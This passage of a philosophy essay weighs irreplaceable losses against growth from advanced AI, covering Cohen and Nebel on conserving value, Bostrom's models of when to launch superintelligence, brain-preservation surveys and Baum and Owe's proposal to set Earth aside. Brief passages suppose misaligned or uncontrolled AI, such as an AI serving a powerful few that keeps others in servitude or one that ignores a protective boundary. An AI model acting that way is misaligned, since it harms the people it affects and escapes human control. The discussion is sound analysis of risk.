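Nebel proposes that it matters who or what suffered a loss. On this view, each person's good is a separate quantity, so making one person happier does not compensate another for being worse off. Value therefore differs from mass, where one three-gram object can replace another with nothing missing. Nebel extends this view to anything worth caring about for its own sake, which may include artworks and ecosystems. People have reason to preserve such a thing because destroying it is bad for the thing itself. If so, later wealth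 cannot compensate a forest that no longer exists. Many readers will doubt that a forest has a good of its own, but the same reasoning applies to people, who clearly do.

Suppose 2,000 people with their own language live on a stretch of coast, and an energy company takes the land for power plants and data centers. The development adds 1,000 units of wealth, all owned by people elsewhere. The residents would have accepted 10 units as full compensation, so the net gain is 990 units, but nobody pays them. They scatter to several cities, where their children grow up speaking other languages.

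Some economists would count this as an improvement. Under the Kaldor–Hicks test, a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never pay them. The test may be a reasonable way to choose between road projects if the same people gain from some and lose from others, but it is much less reasonable if one community loses its homeland and has no share in later projects.

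The strategy-stealing argument doesn't address this problem, because it is about humanity's total share, not how people divide it. Humanity could keep all of its 99% while the people who lost the coast own almost none of that share.

Paying people later might not be enough. By the time the wealth exists, the adults who lost their home may have died. The money could help their grandchildren, who did not suffer the same loss, but it would do nothing for those who did. The people who set the price may also misjudge what was lost. An official who sees one coast among hundreds may honestly think that another would do just as well. Sophia Conference's *Why The Rose Matters* (2025) uses Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince* to explain how something can be irreplaceable to a particular person. The prince despairs when he learns that his rose is a common flower, until a fox helps him see that his history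 with it makes it unique.

The plan could give communities shares in the accumulated wealth from the start, so that those who bear the losses also own some of the gains. It could also let them refuse to give up a homeland, which would help protect them from losses that no payment can make up for. But if thousands of groups can refuse, some may block projects that would benefit everyone or hold out for enormous payments. It is also impossible to ask future generations or wild animals for their consent.

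### Status quo bias and the reversal test

Cohen may just be defending a common error. *Against Conservatism About Value* treats his principle as status quo bias turned into a theory. Animal Ethics, an advocacy organization, defines that bias as preferring the current state of affairs simply because it is current.

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect this bias in a 2006 article on human enhancement. Their reversal test applies to people who think that changing some quantity in one direction would be bad. If they think a change in the other direction would also be bad, they should explain why the present amount happens to be about right. If they can't, they may be biased. For example, someone might hate to see the world lose a thousand languages but have no wish to invent a thousand new ones and raise children to speak them. To pass the test, they would need to explain why today's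 number is the best.

This person can reply that they care about the languages people already speak, not about how many languages there are. Nebel's view offers the kind of explanation the test requires for treating loss and creation differently. Many philosophers think it can't be better for a person to come into existence than never to exist, because if the person had never existed, there would have been nobody to be worse off. If this also holds for other things worth caring about for their own sake, then destroying a language can be bad for that language, but failing to invent one isn't bad for anything.

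Cohen replied in a footnote that the test did not apply to his view. Bostrom and Ord had asked only whether the consequences of a change would be good on balance, and had left room for other moral considerations. Cohen already accepted that keeping something could mean having less value overall. But if the feeling that existing things deserve cherishing comes from a known psychological bias, it is still poor evidence for the first step of his argument.

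Nebel (2015), in *Status quo bias, rationality, and conservatism about value*, argues that favoring the status quo is sometimes fully rational. Nebel thinks theories that judge preferences only from the person's own point of view cannot plausibly condemn the bias. If some things are instead worth wanting whatever people think, existing valuable things may deserve special concern, and favoring them would then not be a mistake. Critics will say that this assumes what Cohen needed to prove, but the argument does show that finding a preference for the status quo is not enough to discredit it. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) tries to avoid the dispute by arguing that a thing's qualities can directly give people reason to conserve it. Someone could then defend an ancient forest by pointing to its qualities, without giving it credit for already existing.

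### The cost of preserving things

All preservation uses resources that people could use for something else. Land in a nature reserve cannot hold a hospital, and the money for a language archive could buy medicine. Cohen called conservatism "an expensive taste" because conservatives give up value to keep valuable things.

The view becomes alarming if people treat irreplaceability as overriding everything else. Matthes quotes the writer Harold Nicolson, who said in 1944 that he would save St Mark's in Venice even if it meant the deaths of his sons, because "the irreplaceable is more important than the replaceable". That principle doesn't support his conclusion, because his sons were irreplaceable too. When either choice would destroy something irreplaceable, people still have to decide which loss matters more.

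Not everything valuable needs to last forever. Nebel's example is chalk drawings on a pavement. People may be sorry to see them fade but have no reason to keep them permanently. A living language changes, and its speakers may want to change it. People can protect it from destruction without keeping it as it was when first recorded.

Bader points out that Cohen also left open how the extra weight depends on a thing's value. Suppose every existing valuable thing gets the same extra 10. A hundred rare mosses worth 1 each then count for 1,100, while a cathedral worth 500 counts for 510. Without the extra weight, the cathedral would count for more, 500 to 100. If the extra weight instead rose faster than value, it would favor a few great things over many small ones. An AI told to protect whatever is irreplaceable would have to make such choices itself.

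### Suffering in wild ecosystems

Some people concerned about animals doubt that wild ecosystems are good. Many species produce far more young than can survive. If a pair of fish produces a million eggs and the population stays the same size, only two of the offspring on average survive to replace their parents. Many of the rest die soon after hatching, from hunger, disease or predators. If those young can suffer, and their suffering outweighs the happiness of the survivors, then the ecosystem contains more suffering than happiness. Destroying it would harm the animals killed in the process, but its absence afterwards might not be a loss.

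This objection does not apply to languages, cultures or historical records. Even for ecosystems, whether it holds depends on which animals can feel, how early in life they begin to, and how a few minutes of dying compare with years of living. Nobody has measured the balance of good and bad experiences in these animals' lives. Someone might also value a species for its beauty or its evolutionary history, but would then have to explain why that is worth so much suffering.

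The objection does raise a problem for Cohen's principle. Bader asks whether, if existing good things deserve extra protection, existing bad things deserve extra hostility. Suppose existing bad things count as 10% worse than they are. An ecosystem worth −100 then counts as −110, so replacing it with one worth −105 looks like an improvement. Once the replacement exists, it counts as −115.5, so replacing it with one worth −112 looks like an improvement too. A series of these apparent improvements would keep making the world worse. Cohen could avoid this by applying the bias only to good things, but he would need a reason for treating good and bad things differently.

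A better reply on behalf of conservation is that people who destroy an ecosystem may be unable to bring it back if they change their minds, whereas people who keep it can still reduce the suffering in it or remove it if they later conclude that it does more harm than good. This gives anyone who is unsure a strong reason to wait. But animals that suffer in the meantime gain nothing from whatever people decide later. Someone who is confident that suffering predominates in nature could therefore reject the delay on the same grounds that others use to reject the destruction of a homeland.

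## The view that deaths before the outcome are the largest loss

Some people agree that later wealth cannot make up for every loss, and think human deaths are the worst of the irreplaceable ones. About 170,000 people die every day. If advanced AI could cure disease and reverse aging, everyone who died before then would miss a far longer life, and no later wealth could benefit them. Rapid growth causes most other losses on Earth, such as the clearing of forests, so delaying it would reduce them. But age and disease kill people regardless of growth, and a delay would mean that more people die before the cures arrive.

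Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, turned this thought into a series of models. He took a person-affecting view, which judges outcomes by how they affect particular people, here those already alive, and not by how many people come to exist. He found that, on this view, existing people should often accept a high risk of catastrophe to get superintelligence soon. His earlier paper "Astronomical Waste" had counted everyone who might ever live and put safety far ahead of speed.

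### When launching raises life expectancy

Bostrom compared humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. The operation might kill the patient today, but without it the disease will eventually do so. He thought this was a better comparison than Russian roulette, in which a player who doesn't pull the trigger is safe.

In Bostrom's simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now or never do. Without it, the average person alive has about 40 years left, roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). He assumed that superintelligence would let medicine keep everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. The average remaining life would then be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years.

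Suppose launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once. It raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The threshold is so high because the prize is 35 times what people already have. A gambler who cared only about average winnings would likewise stake $40 on a 3% chance of $1,400.

The general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀ · m₁)/(q₁ · m₀).

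Here m₀ is the fraction of living people who die each year before the launch, and m₁ is the fraction who die each year after a successful one. The quality of a year of life is q₀ before and q₁ after. If a constant fraction m of people die each year, the average remaining life is 1/m years. People therefore have q₀/m₀ quality-adjusted years ahead of them now and would have q₁/m₁ after a success. Launching is better if (1 − x) · q₁/m₁ is larger than q₀/m₀, and rearranging this gives the condition.

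Bostrom's figures are m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. The highest acceptable risk is then 97.1% if life is equally good before and after superintelligence, and 98.6% if later life is twice as good. These results depend heavily on how far medicine extends life. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average remaining life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33% at equal quality and 67% if later life were twice as good.

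### How long to wait

People could also launch later, after more work on safety. In Bostrom's next model, the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year while people go on dying of ordinary causes. Waiting is worthwhile for as long as the fall in risk outweighs those deaths. The best time to launch comes when the risk has dropped to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

where r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. (If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g).)

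When safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, this stopping point is about 19%. If the risk starts at 20%, it falls to that level in eight months, and if it starts at 50%, in a little over nine years. The wait is longest when progress is fairly slow, because fast progress lowers the risk sooner and very slow progress lowers it too little to justify the deaths that occur while waiting.

Bostrom then added discounting, which gives less weight to years further in the future. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years has a present value of only about 33 years, while the 40 years that people can already expect are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice the life people would risk for it, so the 97% threshold in the now-or-never model falls to about 44%. If later life is also twice as good as life today, the threshold rises to about 72%.

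He also allowed for people valuing extra years less when they already expect many. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, even though the gamble leaves their life expectancy unchanged. The table gives the best delay for five combinations of starting risk and safety progress. Each results column after the first keeps the changes from the columns before it.

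| Starting risk | Yearly fall in risk | Counting years of life only | Adding 3% discounting | Adding life twice as good | Adding less value for extra years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years | None | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
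| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 76 years | 27 years | 32 years |

The delay varies widely in the rows with slow progress, from none to 29 years in one case. The assumptions about value make little difference where safety improves quickly.

Safety work probably won't proceed at a steady pace. Until somebody has built a system capable of superintelligence, researchers can only study weaker ones. Once it exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their own work. Bostrom expected a few weeks or months of very rapid progress at first, then about a year of fairly fast progress, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to build the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely. He summed this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Sometimes it is even best to speed up the building of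 the system, because a year of safety work achieves more once it exists.

A pause at that point also lets people act on what they learn. Bostrom modeled a series of safety tests, with an early launch if the system keeps passing and a longer wait if it keeps failing. This approach works better than any launch date fixed in advance, provided that the people in charge are willing to delay the launch when a test fails.

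He was wary of pauses in practice because a badly designed one could push development toward less careful companies or into secret military programs, or become a permanent ban. He thought the least dangerous kind was for the leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, since that pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. It would also probably be short, because he estimated the current lead at a few months.

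The best launch date varies from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch. Giving extra weight to whoever is worst off therefore tends to shorten the wait. The wait would be longer if a life were complete at about 70 and later years added little, because a launch would then mainly endanger the young. Bostrom rejected that idea and thought people find it plausible because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He noted that even under present conditions, more than two thirds of hospital patients over 80 in one study would give up at most a month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health.

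### The price of one year

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people would die during a year's delay, or roughly 0.75% of the 8.3 billion alive. Suppose the risk of universal death is 20%, and a year of safety work would cut it by a tenth, to 18%. That would save an expected 166 million lives, so waiting is clearly better. If the risk is 5%, the same one-tenth cut lowers it by half a percentage point and saves about 41 million lives, fewer than would be lost during the delay. The lives saved and lost are equal when the risk is around 7.5%.

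This is well below the 19% launch threshold the formula gives for the same rate of safety progress. The gap arises because Bostrom assumed a constant death rate with an average of 40 years of life remaining, which implies that 1/40 of everyone alive, or 2.5%, dies each year. That would be over 200 million people, more than three times the real number. Most people alive are young enough that their deaths are decades away, so far fewer of them would die during a short delay than the model implies.

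With the actual rate of 0.75% in the same formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has dropped to about 6%. Starting from a 20% risk, the wait is about eleven years instead of eight months. (The true wait is somewhat shorter, because the death rate of people now alive would rise as they aged.) Someone who cares only about existing people therefore has less reason to hurry than Bostrom's tables suggest, at least where safety work is making steady progress.

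The effect of the safety work is the least certain number in the example. Demographers count deaths fairly accurately, but nobody has measured how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone, or how much a year of research would change that. If a year of work reduced the risk only from 20% to 19.8%, it would save about 17 million expected lives, and waiting for it would lose more lives than it saved.

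### What the models leave out

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objected strongly to Bostrom's paper. Bostrom had counted only people alive today, and mostly their well-being, with little room for anything else they want. Häggström cares about future generations, for instance, and the models give that wish no weight. He also thought that hardly anyone would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. His main demand was that a solid majority of humanity consent before anyone takes such a risk. He conceded that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but complained that Bostrom had not mentioned consent at all.

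Bostrom had written that he was exploring only one perspective and would leave the others for future work. Häggström called this a "deniability clause" and argued that if policymakers read the paper as advice, Bostrom is responsible for having chosen to publish this half of the analysis first.

Bostrom answered similar complaints in the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thought it might be one part of a more plausible view, and that studying each part separately is a reasonable way to approach a complicated subject. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, had objected that the surgery comparison hands the patient's decision to a social planner. Bostrom replied that a patient who will make the decision can still use an analysis of the risks. That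 is a fair answer about analysis, but it does not address Häggström's demand, because billions of people would undergo the same operation and most of them have no way to refuse it.

A footnote caused further trouble. Bostrom wrote there that the risk in his models could stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies, as well as for the chance that everyone does. A commenter took him at his word and compared two offers:

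- **A gamble.** There is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for about 1,400 years.
- **A cull.** A random 97% of people die for certain, and the other 3% live for about 1,400 years.

The now-or-never model scores these equally, though most people would find the second monstrous. The commenter added that anyone with even slight concern for future generations should think the gamble is worse, because survivors of the cull could still have descendants.

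Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only the conditions under which life expectancy rises, and that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" on that basis. He also saw reasons to treat killing people at random differently from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match. Some people care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances, and the cull leaves survivors and victims very unequal.

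The point about killing is a good one, but it doesn't answer the commenter's second argument. If the cull were a natural disease that kills 97% of people, and the gamble were a disease with a 97% chance of killing everyone, nobody would be murdered in either case and the expected number of deaths would be the same. Most people would still think the second disease is worse, because it would probably end humanity. Bostrom's more elaborate models also leave out this difference. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 5% a year, the best time to launch in these models comes while there is still a 32% chance that everyone dies.

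Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the discussion took place, took this objection further. He argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on any small chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments act more as if they serve existing citizens than as if they serve everyone who might ever live. Habryka agreed that few people care about future generations as much as their own, but said that this is very different from not minding human extinction as long as everyone now alive is happy.

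Habryka's distinction greatly affects the results. The commenter who raised the footnote recalculated the simplest timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the delay grew from eight months to 11 years. These people could still expect to live about 1,000 more years, and the chance of extinction would drop from about 19% to about 6%. The delay was at least four years in every case the commenter tried. So the recommendation to hurry holds only if people barely care about future generations.

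An average also doesn't show who receives the benefit. Suppose superintelligence arrives safely but only a tenth of people get the new medicine. Average life expectancy is then 176 years, and by that measure launching is still better than not launching at any risk below 77%. The other nine tenths would face that risk without getting the medicine. The formula also requires the quality of later life to be positive. Another commenter feared that an AI aligned only with a powerful few might keep everyone else in inescapable servitude, and for those people a longer life would make the outcome worse.

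### Preserving people until medicine can revive them

The case for hurrying depends on deaths during the wait being permanent. If later medicine could revive people who die this year, delay would cause much less loss. Christiano's last resort for keeping humans safe is to store them alive and revive them later, which would rely on an advanced AI. Today's preservation organizations have to start with people who have just died, and they cannot revive anyone.

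They use two main approaches. In cryopreservation, technicians replace much of the body's water with chemicals that limit ice formation and then cool the body to very low temperatures. In aldehyde fixation, chemicals such as formaldehyde link the brain's proteins and stop them from decaying. Aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation combines the two. In *Structural brain preservation*, McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Sparks and colleagues (2024) explain the hope behind these methods: if the brain's physical structure encodes memory and personality, keeping it intact may preserve what is needed to restore the person. They acknowledge that nobody has proved this.

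Surgeons sometimes cool a patient deeply and stop the heart for half an hour, during which the brain shows no electrical activity. Patients routinely wake with their memories, so long-term memories can survive without continuous brain activity. According to *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, *Caenorhabditis elegans* worms that had learned a behavior still showed it after researchers cryopreserved and revived them. One of the article's authors ran that experiment, and no other laboratory has repeated it. The worm has about 300 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

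In June 2026 the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported, in *تجربة ناجحة لحفظ الدماغ من التلف بعد الوفاة*, that an American company had set off a debate among scientists by announcing that it had preserved the brain's fine structure after death. This would be a real advance, but it would help the person who died only if the structure holds their memories and somebody can eventually use it.

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked neuroscientists about this. Between August and October 2024 they emailed researchers who had published on how the brain stores memories and people listed in the programs of a computational neuroscience conference. They received 312 responses, 33 from the first group and 279 from the second, and 230 people answered every required question. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a brain preserved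 by aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation under ideal conditions.

The median estimate was 41% that such a brain would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories, but answers clustered near 10% and 75% rather than around the median. Whole brain emulation is a harder task because it means building a digital version of a brain that behaves just as the original did. The median estimate that a preserved brain would be enough for this was 40%, rising to 62% if scientists had also recorded the brain's activity beforehand. Respondents gave the first human emulation an even chance of happening by about 2125. That is too late for most people alive today unless somebody preserves them, but well within the thousand years that one plan allows for deciding what humanity wants.

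There are reasons for caution about these figures. Only 12.1% of the memory researchers and 7.3% of the conference group responded. The memory researchers' median was 30%, against 50% for the others, though the difference was not statistically significant. Some respondents called their own answers wild speculation. Kendziorra works at a foundation that promotes preservation, which gives him an interest in the result. The figures also leave out problems outside a laboratory, where a brain may go without blood for hours before it is preserved.

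Doctors are more doubtful. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026) surveyed 334 American physicians in October 2025. The physicians considered a patient preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, whose scans and biopsies showed an intact brain. They gave a median estimate of 25.5% that enough memory and personality remained to make revival technically possible. Asked more generally whether preservation might allow revival, 28% found it plausible and 47% implausible. The 25.5% is an estimate that the information survives under excellent conditions, and a customer would also need somebody to develop the means of revival and choose to use it. Tomorrow.bio, which sells cryopreservation, nevertheless advertises the survey as showing that physicians see "a relevant chance" of revival working.

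The law makes those excellent conditions hard to reach. In animal experiments, researchers can begin preservation while the animal is under deep anesthesia and its heart is still beating. As far as Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues know, no country allows this for people, even for a patient who has chosen assisted dying. Of the physicians they surveyed, 44% would allow it in that case and 29% would not. 71% would let a dying patient take a drug that prevents clots, which can block the preserving chemicals from reaching the brain.

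For now, preservation makes almost no difference to the number of lives lost to delay. Organizations have preserved several hundred people, and about that many die every few minutes. If technicians preserved everyone who died and a quarter eventually came back, a year's delay would mean about 46 million permanent deaths instead of 62 million. That would be a large improvement, but most of the reason to hurry would remain.

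Some commenters on Bostrom's paper thought he should have compared launching early with preserving people and waiting. He agreed that progress in preservation, or better still in longevity medicine, would make the best delay longer. He also thought there was a reasonable chance that existing methods preserve enough. But he saw formidable social obstacles, since very few people sign up, and being cut off from everyone they know makes preservation less attractive.

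### Whether the revived person would be the same

Even a perfect record of someone's brain might not be enough to bring that person back, and whether it is may depend on how the revival works. If doctors repaired and restarted the original brain, the case would resemble that of the cooled surgical patient, and nearly everyone thinks the patient who wakes is the one who went to sleep. A longer interruption does not obviously change this. The harder case is an emulation, in which scientists scan the brain, perhaps destroying it, and run a digital version.

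Supporters of emulation can argue that a person is a pattern of memories, character and abilities, and survives wherever that pattern continues. The atoms in a living body change over time, but the person stays the same. On this view, if an emulation remembers a childhood because that childhood shaped the scanned brain, it continues the same life.

The main difficulty is that a pattern can have more than one instance. If scientists ran two emulations from the same scan, each would remember being the dead person, but they would be two individuals who could disagree, so they can't both be that one person. And if the scan did no damage, few people would agree to a painless death just because their emulation was already running. Scanning preserves the kind, but people usually think of themselves as particulars.

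Defenders can reply that this puts too much weight on identity. Perhaps people should want someone to carry on their memories and projects, whether or not that person is strictly the same one. This may well comfort a widow whose husband returns as an emulation. But the reply helps a person-affecting view less than it helps most others. If the emulation is a new person, its happiness benefits somebody who did not exist when the decision was made, and the person who died has gained nothing. A total utilitarian, by contrast, could treat a good emulation as a full replacement.

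Philosophers have not settled whether an accurate emulation of somebody would be the same person, and the question may not have a factual answer that better neuroscience could reveal. The chance of recovering somebody's memories is therefore only an upper limit on the chance of getting that person back. Someone who is 40% confident of an accurate emulation, and sees a 50% chance that it would be the same person, should count preservation as a 20% chance of survival.

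### Speed for people and delay for everything else

Someone who regards deaths as the largest loss will disagree with conservationists about delay. Delay gives biologists time to collect seeds and linguists time to record the last speakers of a language. But if ten million species were each worth waiting five weeks for, as in the earlier example about uncertain values, about 6 million people would die during the wait for each species. Hardly anyone would openly accept that many deaths for an obscure beetle. A conservationist might reply that people would have died in those weeks anyway, and that failing to save someone is different from destroying something. This distinction doesn't matter in Bostrom's argument, because the person who misses the cure dies either way.

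The view conflicts just as much with the argument from the size of the future. For a total utilitarian who expects an enormous future, cutting the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point easily justifies a year's delay. For someone who counts only existing people, that reduction saves an expected 830,000 lives, but the delay loses 62 million. Both sides might want aligned AI systems to gather resources quickly once they exist, but they disagree sharply about how long to spend making sure the systems are aligned.

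This view conflicts with conservation only in part, because people need medicine quickly but can wait for other kinds of growth. Medical research needs laboratories, computers and clinical trials, but it may not need mines and factories across a continent. Once treatments had brought everyone's death rate down to Bostrom's figure for life after a successful launch, about 6 million people would die during a further year of waiting, instead of 62 million. Bostrom wrote that if people became safe both individually and as a civilization, the person-affecting view would favor a much slower and more cautious pace of AI development. Existing people could then take centuries to decide what to do with Earth and still be alive to do it.

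Saving people would sometimes save other things too. The last fluent speakers of an endangered language are often old, and a treatment that let them live another century would give their grandchildren that long to learn from them. The hardest cases are those in which the medicine depends on construction that destroys something. If moving a data center to spare a rare habitat delayed a cure for aging by one day, 170,000 more people would die. Sparing a single site would seldom cause that long a delay, but a rule that protected every such site might.

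## The view that Earth should be set aside while growth happens elsewhere

Some people think humans should leave Earth largely as it is and let growth happen in space, where nearly all the matter and energy within reach lies. If people could build mines, power plants and data centers there, away from forests, they might preserve Earth and still grow rich.

### The Earth-Cosmos Binary

In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) imagine a genie that grants humanity a single wish. The genie can do anything physics allows, such as taking planets apart to build solar collectors, but it cannot reason morally, so people have to tell it what to aim for. Advanced AI might one day give people something close to this power.

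Someone might ask a genie for radical optimization, which means rearranging matter until it scores as highly as possible by some standard. For example, a planet might become a giant mind that enjoys itself. Human bodies did not evolve to be morally ideal, so a genie told to maximize happiness might replace everyone with something happier. Baum and Owe ask whether people should agree to this if the replacements would be better in every way that matters morally, and they ask the same about all life on Earth.

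Their answer is to divide the cosmos in two. People would preserve Earth and some of the space around it for humans and other life from Earth, and radically optimize everything else they can reach. Baum and Owe leave three choices open:

- **Where the boundary runs.** It could enclose Earth and its surroundings, the Solar System or the whole Milky Way.
- **What standard to use outside it.** This could be happiness, or a mixture of values such as happiness and biodiversity.
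- **What to do inside it.** Preservation allows for change within limits, so people could go on altering life on Earth as long as they did not end it.

Baum alone published a later version in the journal *Futures* in April 2026, and calls it "a rough proposal" in a list of *Publications*.

The idea has several predecessors. Cockell and Horneck suggested planetary parks, regions of other planets that settlers would leave in their original state. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered turning almost all of the reachable universe into matter that experiences as much pleasure as possible, while keeping the Milky Way for humans. In Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, AIs instead occupy Earth and the inner Solar System, and humans move outward. Sunlight is strongest near the Sun, so AIs that wanted energy would have a reason to prefer Stross's version.

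### What each side gives up

The division is an attractive compromise because neither side loses much. If about 10 billion galaxies are reachable, the optimizers lose only one part in 10 billion by setting aside the whole Milky Way. The argument from scale implies that they should accept this loss if the agreement raises the odds of a good future by a larger proportion, for instance by making a ruinous war slightly less likely. Baum and Owe take the danger of such a war seriously because people who disagree about the fate of the cosmos may also have nuclear weapons.

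Preservationists would give up the chance for life from Earth to spread. So far, that life has done very little outside the Solar System apart from sending five probes toward interstellar space and observing the stars.

A bargain among the people who control the technology would still leave out most of those it affects. Wild animals cannot negotiate, and neither can the beings that optimizers would create. Baum and Owe accept that this limits how fair any agreement could be.

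They also present the division as a hedge. If people told an AI to maximize happiness and it filled the cosmos with worthless smiley faces, Earth would still be there. But Baum and Owe note that some failures might also destroy the boundary. The hedge therefore works better against choosing the wrong values than against losing control of the AI.

### Objections from optimizers and preservationists

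A committed optimizer will object to sparing Earth. People who value forests for their richness may think it better to turn a desert into a forest than to preserve the desert, and by the same reasoning the forest should be replaced with something richer still. Baum and Owe concede that setting Earth aside is suboptimal from this point of view, and they agree that it is wrong to favor humans merely for being human. They think the case for compromise is stronger overall, but say they cannot definitively reject the objection. Using Earth as well would add only a minute fraction to the total, so an optimizer would have to be very confident in one standard of value to destroy all known life for that gain.

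Preservationists object that the proposal gives away too much. Natural processes shaped other planets without human direction, just as they shaped the dunes in Elliot's example, and some philosophers think it parochial to judge those planets by Earth's standards. Baum and Owe reply that turning Earth into another dead planet is almost unthinkable, so turning dead planets into Earths seems clearly good. But part of what makes the loss of Earth terrible is that it destroys something that already exists, and transforming a dead planet does that too. Still, Cohen's bias gives little protection to things of little value, so it would probably permit the conversion of most barren rocks, though Saturn's rings would be harder to give up.

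For such cases, Baum and Owe suggest reserves elsewhere, especially around any planet with native life. They call this pattern "Indigenous Cosmic Cheese", with the reserves as the holes.

Another of their variants helps with the worry that people will keep sacrificing the present for a larger future. Suppose the optimizers discover a better method after they have transformed the nearest stars. They could start again, or they could leave the first region as it is and use the new method only farther out. If they make the second choice each time, they will create a series of rings around Earth, each preserving what an earlier period made.

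People could also put off the whole decision, as the accumulation plan recommends. Baum and Owe do not judge whether that would be wise. Delay fits fairly well with setting Earth aside, since people could protect Earth now and choose a standard for the rest of the cosmos later. For now, they would need to agree only on a boundary and what to protect inside it.

### A permanent sanctuary for humans

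The forum post *Sanctuary for Humans* recommends a similar reserve for a different reason. If people keep AI under control, they will probably decide what fills the universe, and some of the options leave no place for humans. The post argues that you can't think clearly about such options "with a gun pointed at your head". It proposes committing to reserve Earth or the Solar System for humans forever, so that people can consider what should fill the rest of the universe without fearing for their own survival.

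Suppose digital people can live equally good lives on a thousandth of the resources that biological people need. Someone who judges outcomes by the number of good lives should then consider a digital universe a thousand times better than a biological one. People who expect to die in the transition might reject that conclusion whether or not it is true. The sanctuary would remove much of this bias by setting aside one star system out of perhaps a septillion (10²⁴), by the post's estimate. Even if only 10²¹ stars are reachable, a very small improvement in the decision would be worth more than the star system set aside.

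The argument depends on people believing the promise that Earth will be set aside. They have no reason to relax if a later government or AI could revoke the sanctuary, and the proposal does not explain how to prevent that.

A sanctuary for humans also would not necessarily protect anything else on Earth. If its population grew by 1% a year, it would be about 21,000 times larger after a thousand years, and the inhabitants would have used up whatever wild land the boundary had protected from industry. They would need rules about what they may do inside the sanctuary, or a right to leave.

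### Moving industry off the planet

Industry might leave Earth for ordinary economic reasons, as Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, described in the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. Humanity now uses roughly 10¹³ watts, and about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the top of Earth's atmosphere. Capturing 5% to 10% of that sunlight would supply over a million watts per person, while a human body runs on about 100. About two billion times as much energy is available in the rest of the Solar System as on Earth.

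Shulman pointed out that a very rich society would be rich enough to leave some of Earth's energy unused. If people wanted to keep floating solar panels off the oceans, they could get their power from space. They could also move computing there, because it produces information, which doesn't have to be made near the people who use it. AI researchers running on chips in orbit could design a drug and send the design to Earth.

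Moving growth elsewhere would suit both people who want cures quickly and people who want to save habitats. Hospitals, farms and homes would still take up land, but data centers and the power plants that supply them are among the easiest things to put elsewhere.

The difficulty is that society has to become rich first, and Shulman expected strong pressure to build on Earth in the meantime. A country that allowed rapid construction might raise its income a hundredfold and gain a military advantage, and much of the ocean belongs to no country. (Whether humans could resist this pressure without losing influence is a separate question.)

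Setting Earth aside would also leave open who gets everything else. Shulman imagined a state whose robots double in number every month. After a year it would have 4,096 times as many and might hold the Moon and the asteroids before any rival arrived. People who stayed on a protected Earth could then have a far stronger neighbor, and Earth would stay protected only as long as that neighbor allowed.

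### What Earth's sunlight would cost

An economy that kept growing in space might eventually want all of the Sun's light. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg worked out how machines could take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors. Under their assumptions, this would take 31 years, with most of the material moved in the last four. A complete swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun would leave Earth without direct sunlight.

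Earth catches only a small part of that light. Seen from the Sun, it is a disc of radius R at distance D, so its share is the disc's area divided by the area of a sphere of radius D:

πR²/4πD² = (6,370 km)²/(4 × (149.6 million km)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

That is about 4.5 parts in ten billion, or one part in 2.2 billion.

Letting this light through costs the swarm more than that, because the Sun is so wide. A collector shades some of Earth if it lies on a straight line between any point on the Sun's face and any point on Earth. Together these lines form a tapering beam, as wide as the Sun at one end and as wide as Earth at the other. Mercury's average distance from the Sun is 0.387 times Earth's, so where the beam crosses the swarm its half-width is

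h = (0.613 × 696,000 km) + (0.387 × 6,370 km) ≈ 429,000 km.

Earth circles the Sun once a year, and the beam sweeps around with it. If the collectors stay in fixed positions, they have to leave a whole ring empty. The ring is 2h wide and 2πa long, where a is Mercury's distance, 57.9 million km. Dividing its area by the area of the sphere gives

4πah/4πa² = h/a ≈ 0.0074,

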